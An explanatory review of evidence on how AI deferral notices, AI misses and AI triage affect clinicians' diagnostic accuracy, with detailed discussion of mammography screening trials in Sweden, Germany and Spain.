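The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Participants did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its classification. Seeing the classification raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Participants followed the AI more when they were unsure, and they tended to do worse on the photographs it got wrong. Without seeing its classification, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it got right but only 50.5%, no better than chance, of those it got wrong.

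Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the notice to mean a photograph was hard, so they concentrated more. Jabbour and colleagues use the same idea, that a deferral signals difficulty, to explain why clinicians did worse. Both could be right if extra effort helps in one task and not in the other, though neither experiment tested this. Someone who looks longer at a grassy horizon may spot a gazelle, while a clinician who thinks longer about a written case has no new information to find.

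A more important difference is probably how much of the AI's output disappears when it defers. The Serengeti task asked only one question, so when the AI deferred without showing its answer, participants saw only the photograph. In the respiratory task, the AI withheld its output on one condition but still showed it for the others, which gave clinicians a ready explanation for the patient's symptoms and perhaps a reason to stop looking. Participants in the Serengeti task also had to say whether an animal was present, whereas a clinician could leave out a treatment by doing nothing.

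The main results from the Serengeti study are also accuracies, so they don't show whether the notice changed the balance between missed animals and false sightings. Accuracy could have risen even if that balance shifted as it did among clinicians. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the benefit would carry over to other data, other uses or people with more expertise, although the notice helped both of the experts on the Serengeti photographs who took the same survey.

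### Trust after a deferral

Developers sometimes worry that users will lose confidence in a system that abstains. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simple task in which 108 participants decided whether phrases such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand" came from someone describing a laptop or a jacket. On ambiguous phrases, participants were right 76% of the time when simulated software gave the correct answer, 69% when it abstained and 42% when it gave the wrong answer. Their ratings of the software's competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the three versions, but with about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of trust. Nobody did the task without the software, so the 69% can't be compared with unaided performance.

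Abstaining may change how people treat the AI's next answer, and the direction of the change may depend on the person. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group in advance that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and this group saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

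Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of this later advice was 38.2% in the group that always got advice and 53.3% in the group that had seen the AI abstain. Among everyone else it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts who always got advice grew less willing to take it. Those who saw the AI abstain did not become more willing, but the abstentions seem to have prevented this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstaining spared these participants some of the effort of weighing advice against their own opinion, but they estimate that this effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference between the two groups.

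All of the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. In a hospital, clinicians who become more receptive after a deferral might also accept more of the AI's mistakes. The respiratory experiment gives some indication that clinicians' receptiveness did not change much. On conditions where the AI gave predictions, which were mostly accurate, diagnostic accuracy was 86% in the deferral group and 85% in the group that saw every prediction.

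### How firm is the evidence on missed treatments?

The biggest weakness in the respiratory experiment is that the cases without AI always came first. The experiment randomized whether clinicians saw wrong predictions or deferrals, but not the order of the cases with and without AI. By the seventh or eighth case, a clinician who was tired or in a hurry might have selected fewer treatments, and so missed more, whatever the AI did. Missed treatments rose by about ten points in both groups, which is consistent with this explanation. Clinicians in both groups missed fewer treatments on the conditions where the AI gave accurate predictions, which is evidence against it, but accurate predictions could have made up for fatigue. A group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown whether missed treatments rise in later cases even without AI.

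The experiment also can't show whether the notice itself caused the harm. Clinicians in the deferral group saw two things they hadn't seen earlier, a notice about one condition and scores for the others. A comparison group that saw the same scores but nothing about the deferred condition would help separate the two effects, although the unexplained omission might itself affect how clinicians respond.

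Some features of the design probably made deferral look better than it would in use. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses when they chose which predictions to hide. A real system would have to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would hide more correct answers and show more wrong ones. Other features could have made clinicians look worse. The clinicians spent a median of about 20 minutes on nine cases, could not examine the patient or order another test, and had learned what a deferral meant from one made-up example about objects in a street scene. In practice, a doctor unsure about pneumonia can start antibiotics and stop them the next day.

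The results also support the earlier warning against using clinicians' overall accuracy to predict their accuracy on deferred cases. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed 80% of the conditions correctly where the AI was mostly right, but only 66% where it was mostly wrong (both figures from the August 2025 version). The decisions the AI mostly got wrong were harder for people too, as they were in the Serengeti.

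Azad, Krumholz and Saria (2026), whom Jabbour and colleagues quote, call deferral a "first-class safety mechanism". The respiratory experiment supports this for unnecessary treatment, since deferral prevented most of what wrong predictions would have caused, but not for missed treatment. By contrast, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that human oversight in general shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. Their example is a doctor who must justify ignoring an AI's warning about a thyroid nodule. That case involves advice, but deferral hands over responsibility even more plainly. A notice that reads only "the model defers to you" gives the clinician the decision but no information about the patient.

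### Notices and training worth trying

The explanations suggest several changes to the notice. None of the sources describes a test of any of them with clinicians handling deferred cases.

If clinicians take a deferral to mean that the condition is absent, the notice could correct this, for example by stating that the AI has not ruled out pneumonia and that the clinician should assess it separately. It could also give a figure, such as the share of past patients with the same kind of deferral who turned out to have pneumonia, which would have been about half in the respiratory experiment. Clinicians might then treat deferred conditions too readily, so a trial would have to count unnecessary treatments as well as missed ones.

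If the visible scores are the problem, the order in which the screen shows information matters more than the wording. The system could ask for the clinician's opinion on the deferred condition before it shows any scores for the others. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a related design that worked in a different field, in a large experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) on predicting whether defendants would comply with the terms of pretrial release. Participants made their own estimate, and the system then showed its risk score only when it expected the score to be more accurate than that estimate. Participants predicted better this way than when they always saw the score. The experiment did not test whether making an estimate first protects people's judgment in the cases where the score stays hidden, which a hospital would need to know.

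A simpler change would be to make clinicians answer yes or no to each treatment, so that they have to decide to leave one out. This might reduce misses even if nobody knows which explanation is right. But it would also add a question for every condition, and clinicians who see the same form dozens of times a day may learn to click through it.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, so that clinicians remember to consider deferred conditions. A definition alone was evidently not enough. Clinicians could work through practice cases in which they see a deferral, make a decision and then learn the diagnosis, with enough of them to show how often a deferred condition is present. Participants in the Serengeti experiment first worked through ten practice photographs with explanations, but they all had the same practice, so the results don't show whether it contributed to the benefit of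 the notice.

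## What happens when the AI stays silent or marks a case as normal?

Clinicians who see a deferral notice know that the AI has given no answer, but many systems show nothing when they have nothing to flag, so clinicians have to guess why. The AI may have analyzed the image and found nothing, it may not be designed to detect that condition, or the result may have been uncertain, with a score just below the level that triggers a mark.

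When an AI flags nothing, the clinician's response should depend on why. If the AI analyzed the case and found nothing, the clinician has some evidence against disease. If it didn't analyze the case, it has added no evidence, and the clinician should search as they would without it. If its result was uncertain, the clinician should look more closely than usual.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested software that shows how easily a lack of output can be confused with a normal result. The software covers eight abnormal findings and reports each as "Suspected" or "Not Suspected". Only two of the eight can also be reported as "Can't be Analyzed". On an image of the heart's four chambers, the software checks for two of the eight findings and produces no output for any other defect. The researchers did not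 tell the physicians which findings the software covered.

Even when an AI has checked for a disease and found none, the evidence that the patient is free of it can be weaker than it seems. Developers often report the negative predictive value, the share of AI-negative cases that are free of the disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites an emergency department sample in which this figure was 99.7% for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The AI missed one of the four cases among the 346 chest X-rays. Because so few patients had the condition, marking every X-ray as normal would still have given a negative predictive value of 98.8%.

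### Ten readers and fourteen missed cancers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI's misses affect experienced readers. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI, which outlined any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases, gave false prompts on 14 healthy women, and was right in the other 32.

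Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

Readers recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women when they saw the AI's false prompts, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the AI showed three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps a score of 35 reassured readers who had been worried about the same spot.

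If readers had copied the AI, they would have missed more cancers and recalled more healthy women. A general reluctance to recall anyone would explain both results better. The AI may have caused that reluctance, but every reader did the round without AI first, so practice or familiarity with the cases could have contributed.

The eye-tracking differences were smaller. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But the difference is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which seems too small to explain four or five lost cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. When the AI gave a false prompt, the average fixation shortened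 from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which the researchers interpret as a quicker, more superficial review.

AI can also change where radiologists look in an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This is efficient as long as the cancer is in an area the AI has marked.

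Readers also spend less time on cases without marks. In the NHS experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI showed no prompts and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, although images with many prompts may also be harder to read. Radiologists in PRAIM, a large German screening study, spent less time on scans that the AI had tagged as normal. In a chest X-ray study cited by the systematic review, AI saved an average of 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and only on those it had marked negative.

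Missed findings may be harder to correct than false ones, whoever made the mistake, because a false mark gives the second reader something specific to check. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms already marked by a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The radiologists removed 193 of 394 false positives (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). With so few missed cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

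### How prevalence changes a reader's threshold

When disease is rare, readers demand more evidence before they call a case positive. This prevalence effect matters for AI because any system that sorts cases by risk changes how common disease is in each group.

Psychologists describe a reader with two numbers. Let *H* be the share of diseased cases that the reader flags and *F* the share of healthy cases, and let *z* convert each share into a position on a standard bell curve:

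discrimination: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling disease from health. A higher c means the reader needs more evidence to call a case positive, which produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets from 29 publications. The targets included tumours, weapons in luggage and letters on a screen. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices.

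The average shift is probably larger than it would be in a clinic. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, but a screening radiologist may wait years to find out.

The best clinical evidence comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. About 1% of the cases in that workload then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

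With these figures, the formulas above give a threshold of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. Discrimination was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have read more accurately in the laboratory as well as being more willing to call a case abnormal. With only 100 cases, the difference in discrimination could be noise, but conditions in the two settings differed in more than prevalence.

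In an earlier Swedish experiment, breast radiologists from Karolinska University Hospital read mammograms from 758 women without knowing that half of the women had cancer. Six weeks later they read them again with an AI that labelled each examination positive or negative and marked suspicious areas. The table compares their decisions, after double reading and discussion, with the original screening decisions for the same women.

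| | Original screening | Experiment without AI | Experiment with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

The first two columns show the expected effect of reading a set of examinations with many cancers, though the original decisions were made by different radiologists, who had access to biopsy history. Seeing the AI's output then led the two readers to flag fewer examinations, 46% compared with 59% when they read alone. The AI itself flagged 36%, using a threshold that an earlier study had set to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. With the AI's output, the readers changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. They were more likely to reverse a positive reading based on a subtle sign, such as a slight asymmetry, than one based on an obvious sign.

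The imbalance shows that the AI's threshold affects the reader's. It does not prove that a negative label is more persuasive than a positive one, because the radiologists had far more positives than negatives to reconsider. The researchers point out that the AI's effect on readers' thresholds could be useful, because it would make recall rates more consistent between readers. In their experiment, there was a net loss of 23 detected cancers among 379, and 71 fewer healthy women were recalled.

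Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and an AI sorts 7,000 women into a low-risk group with 6 of the cancers and the other 3,000 into a high-risk group with 54. Then 1.8% of the high-risk group has cancer, compared with less than 0.1% of the low-risk group. Readers may recall more women from the high-risk group and miss more of the few cancers in the low-risk group.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift grew with the difference in prevalence in percentage points, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%. A fall from 0.6% to 0.1% is only half a percentage point, so rarity alone may not make screening readers much more cautious than they already are. The "low risk" label could influence them more.

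### AI misses in other kinds of image

Unlike the NHS readers, radiologists in an earlier US chest X-ray experiment moved towards the AI's mistakes both when it wrongly marked X-rays as normal and when it wrongly marked them as abnormal. They read 90 X-rays without AI, then with pretend AI results that labelled each one "Normal" or "Abnormal". On four X-rays with lung cancer that the researchers had labelled "Normal", radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% with it. On eight healthy X-rays labelled "Abnormal", false alarms rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. But the analysis covered five radiologists, so the figures for missed cancers come from about 20 readings in each condition.

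Pathologists have made similar mistakes with microscope slides. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without AI. They missed fewer invasive cancers with AI (35 of 312 readings, compared with about 54 without it), but the AI also caused some misses. In 19 of the 35, the AI had missed the cancer too, and in 5 of those the same pathologist had found it when working alone.

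The fetal ultrasound study had similarly mixed results. Thirteen US physicians detected 54.2% of abnormal findings alone and 88.5% with AI, but they agreed with the AI in 70% of its misses. Physicians working alone missed nearly half of the abnormalities, so they would probably have missed many of these without the AI too. Morisset and several co-authors work for the software's developer.

In some settings, clinicians have caught nearly everything the AI missed. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study of brain bleeds at several centres, radiologists diagnosed all 45 bleeds the AI had missed. They detected 98.9% of bleeds overall, so these scans may have been easy for a specialist. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists overruled the AI on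 52 occasions when it had missed a fracture. That count leaves out the misses that most of the radiologists accepted.

Sometimes the main problem is false positives rather than misses. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study in Munich in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients with four commercial systems. None of the systems consistently improved accuracy, and where accuracy fell, additional false positives were the cause.

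### Do planted errors exaggerate the effect?

Small laboratory studies overstate how often clinicians encounter false negatives. In the NHS experiment, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the AI treated as negative contained a cancer. In a year-long trial at five NHS hospital sites, a commercial AI assessed chest X-rays in the background. It classed 12,422 as normal, and experts identified 31 clinically significant misses among them, or about one in 400.

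The harm to a screening programme therefore depends on how many cancers there are, what share the AI misses, and how much less often readers find those than they would alone. If the AI misses 6 of the 60 cancers in the example of 10,000 women, and detection drops by 32 percentage points as in the NHS experiment, readers would find about two fewer of those six. To make up for this, the AI would need to raise detection of the other 54 by about 3.6 percentage points. A programme could find more cancers overall with AI and still miss some that its readers would have found alone.

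Planted errors could also make the effect on each missed case look too small. Readers may stop relying on an AI when they notice it is often wrong, but check less after seeing it perform well for months. Paola Clauser, a Vienna radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends regular tests on local cases. A laboratory set full of cancers also makes readers more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, so they should miss fewer.

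The NHS readers had little experience of reading with AI, and the study used only one company's product. The 32-point drop it found is good evidence that an AI's misses can mislead specialists, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect would be after a year of routine use.

### Four ways to present a negative result

A developer can leave the screen blank, state that the AI found nothing, state that it did not assess something, or show a score. None of these experiments compared all four on the same cases.

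**Showing no mark** adds nothing to the screen but leaves the clinician to guess what the absence of a mark means. The NHS experiment tested this design. In an older mammography study, readers working without software recognised 46% of the cancers that the software had missed, compared with 21% for a separate group who used it.

A written result of "no finding" or "normal" shows that the AI looked, provided it names what the AI looked for. The chest X-ray experiment used only the word "Normal", without naming what had been checked. Radiologists' miss rate on the wrongly labelled X-rays was lower, at 20.7%, when the system also drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the other X-rays. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped too.

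Marking a case "not assessed" is the most direct way to stop clinicians from mistaking a gap in coverage for reassurance. Morisset and colleagues do not report how physicians responded to "Can't be Analyzed". The nearest evidence comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, where an explicit deferral notice did not prevent clinicians from leaving more conditions untreated.

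Showing the AI's score would help clinicians tell apart cases below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10 and no visible score, a reader sees the same result for mammograms scoring 1 and 9. But the score helps only if clinicians act on it. In the throat biopsy study, all six cancers that both the AI and a pathologist missed had a low confidence score on the screen, and less experienced pathologists still accepted answers as mild as "non-dysplastic" (no precancerous change).

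Developers could instead lower the cut-off so that fewer cases go unmarked. Taib and colleagues want companies to reduce missed cancers but warn that more prompts would lengthen reading times. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested this trade-off in a system where no ophthalmologist reviews the images that the AI marks as negative. Lowering the cut-off recovered some of the lost sensitivity for diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered little sensitivity and gave doctors many more images to review. The paper proposes sending borderline negatives to a person, which would require the system to separate clear negatives from uncertain ones before anyone sees the image.

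## Does AI triage of mammograms keep screening safe and save work?

Researchers in Sweden, Germany and Spain have tested AI triage in ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare and an AI's risk score can determine how many people read a scan. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently (double reading). If they disagree, or in some programmes if either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

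To judge whether AI triage is safe, researchers count both the cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The first count is not enough on its own, because an AI could raise it by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew later. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and counting them takes two or three years of follow-up.

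### Three ways to divide the reading

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with standard double reading.

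In PRAIM, the German study mentioned earlier, two radiologists still read every scan. Those who chose to use the AI software saw a "normal" tag on the scans it rated least suspicious. If they judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

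The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the most radical division of work, in which no one reads the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the main figures.

In the table, each pair of figures gives the arrangement with AI first and standard double reading second.

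| | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised, 105,934 women | Observational, 461,818 women | Paired, 31,301 women |
| Readers for a low-risk scan | One | Two | None |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% and 1.9% | 3.7% and 3.8% (adjusted) | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |
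| Workload | 44% fewer readings | Every scan still read twice | 63.6% lower |

### Sweden: one reader for most scans

The MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence on safety because it assigned women at random and followed them for at least two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and the AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's.

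Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, a margin they chose beforehand. The upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin. At that limit, AI triage would cause about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Anyone who considers that too many would need a larger trial to rule out such an increase.

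The result for sensitivity is firmer. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The calculation adds the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers and asks what share screening caught:

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

About two-thirds of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The rest comes from the 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the gap in interval cancers should have been much wider. Many of them would probably have been found at the next screening round or never have caused trouble. The second possibility is more worrying, but there is some evidence against it, because 53 of the 76 were invasive, most of them small, and the AI group had no more low-grade *in situ* cancers (the kind least likely to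 spread) than the control group. Results from the next round would help by showing whether the control group catches up.

Radiologists did not seem to defer too much to the AI. The researchers told them to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the AI had made an obvious mistake, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the risk score while reading. They hoped to use the prevalence effect, so that readers would be slower to recall a low-risk woman and less likely to dismiss a sign of cancer in a high-risk one. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to switch the marks on only at the end of the reading.

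The trial tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it can't show what each contributed. Single reading may have missed some cancers while the marks helped find a larger number. Screening with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Germany: what happened to the alerts

PRAIM grew out of decision referral, a rule much like CoDoC's, which leaves only the scans with intermediate scores to a radiologist. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this on past German mammograms. At two screening sites new to the AI, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident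 about and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than the radiologist's alone.

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. In PRAIM, where radiologists had the final say, they rejected about half of the alerts they saw. The simulation also used only cancers that screening had detected, so cancers that both original readers had missed could not count as errors for the radiologists or the AI.

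| Stage | Scans | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 | |
| A radiologist had passed the scan, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman was recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

More than a third of the recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because each woman also had a second, independent reader, and those readers could have flagged some of the cancers anyway.

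Nobody knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, and Eisemann and colleagues leave the question to follow-up. If cancer had been as common among these as among the accepted alerts, there would have been about 220 cancers, but the true number is probably lower because radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing alerts.

A British study with longer follow-up shows that such rejections can include cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it, and they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 had appeared as interval cancers, and 52 had been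 found at the next round, three years later.

Experts had recorded the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so the 93 should not all be counted as readers' mistakes. Arbitration also cut the share of healthy women facing recall in the AI arm from 11.8% to 3.2%, as intended. But it reduced the share of future interval cancers flagged in that arm from 32.4% to 8.8%, which removed most of the arm's lead over two human readers, who flagged 5.9%.

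Radiologists may be more wary of AI than of their colleagues. In the simulated double reading by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers were about twice as likely to correct an error made by an AI as one made by a human first reader, mostly by removing false marks. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

On the evidence so far, the "normal" tag in PRAIM seems to have been very reliable. The AI tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them, or about one in 7,700. They recalled 1,905 women to find these 20. However, a cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed would appear only in the interval cancer figures.

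Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on one with an alert. This looks like a sensible use of attention. The figures don't show how much time the AI saved, because the software could not record reading times in the control group, and scans that an AI tags as normal are probably quick to read even without the tag.

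### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

The greatest weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer, and they could already see the AI's "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer had no zoom function and partly because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy scans, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group.

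The researchers therefore had to abandon their original analysis. Instead, they adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read each scan, and gave the most weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
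| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with or without the adjustment, although adjusting more than doubles the difference. The finding that recalls did not rise depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers chose the adjustment method by simulation, and it found almost no effect in a placebo comparison, where none should exist. But the model's only information about each scan was whether it had the tag, so some bias could remain if radiologists also chose their software according to how suspicious an untagged scan looked. Some of the co-authors also work for Vara, which makes the software. PRAIM is therefore better evidence that the arrangement can run at 12 sites with 119 radiologists than it is for the exact size of the benefit.

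### Spain: scans that nobody reads

AITIC used a paired design. Each of the 31,301 examinations had both a standard double reading and an assessment under the AI strategy, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara. Because both strategies were tested on the same women, differences between groups can't explain the result. The design also protected participants, since radiologists still read the low-risk scans as part of standard screening.

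The AI strategy found about one more cancer and recalled about seven more women per 1,000 women, or roughly 30 more cancers and 220 more recalls over the whole trial. The proportion of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

The rise in recalls in Córdoba is surprising given PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. Their calculation removed the recalls from tagged scans and left everything else unchanged. In Córdoba, radiologists read the remaining scans with the AI's help, and the AI's marks, or the knowledge that these women were at higher risk, may have made them more likely to recall women.

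AITIC lacks a count of the cancers that appeared after a normal result. Following the women will show how many of those with a low-risk score had a cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed. Even then, a paired trial can't compare interval cancer rates as MASAI did, because that requires separate groups of women. When one arrangement finds a cancer, doctors treat it, so nobody can observe whether it would have become an interval cancer under the other.

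Leaving scans unread also removes a check on image quality, because a radiologist who sees a blurred or badly positioned image can ask for another. The trial's researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, say a programme would need automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before adopting the strategy. They also raise legal and ethical questions about relying on an AI for the first reading.

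### Where the saved time goes

AI can reduce the number of readings by a much larger share than it reduces radiologists' total work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated the hours for Norway's screening programme. They allowed one minute for each reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for a consensus discussion and an hour for a recall. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of the work of the country's breast radiologists, who also see recalled women and patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that reading time, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total working time.

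A modest rise in recalls could cancel out the time AI saves. If AI saves one minute per woman screened and each recall takes an hour, one extra recall for every 60 women uses up all the time saved. Norway would reach that point if its recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that at 5.5%, recalls would take an extra 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 that AI would save.

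Under the same assumptions, the arrangements in the other trials would still save time after accounting for the added recalls. Per 1,000 women, MASAI saved about 920 readings and added about 1.5 recalls, which would use up around a tenth of the time saved. AITIC saved about 1,270 readings and added 7 recalls, which would use up a third. The AITIC figure is rough because nearly half of its examinations were tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional type of mammogram that takes longer to read.

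These sums count every reading equally, but triage removes the quicker ones. In PRAIM, the mean reading time was 39 seconds for scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. Removing the tagged scans, 56.7% of the total, would therefore save only about 43% of the reading time, and the average time per scan would rise from 51 to 67 seconds. None of these studies measured whether radiologists tire sooner, or read less accurately, when the easy scans are gone.

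Disagreements between the AI and the human reader also create work, and how much depends on local rules. At one of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, only disagreements go to arbitration, and using AI as the second reader raised the number of arbitrations by 142%. The other centre already arbitrated every recall, so the number rose by only 22%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. But some of the work may shift to scarcer staff. In some British services, radiographers read screening mammograms but don't arbitrate, so AI would reduce their work and add to that of the staff who do.

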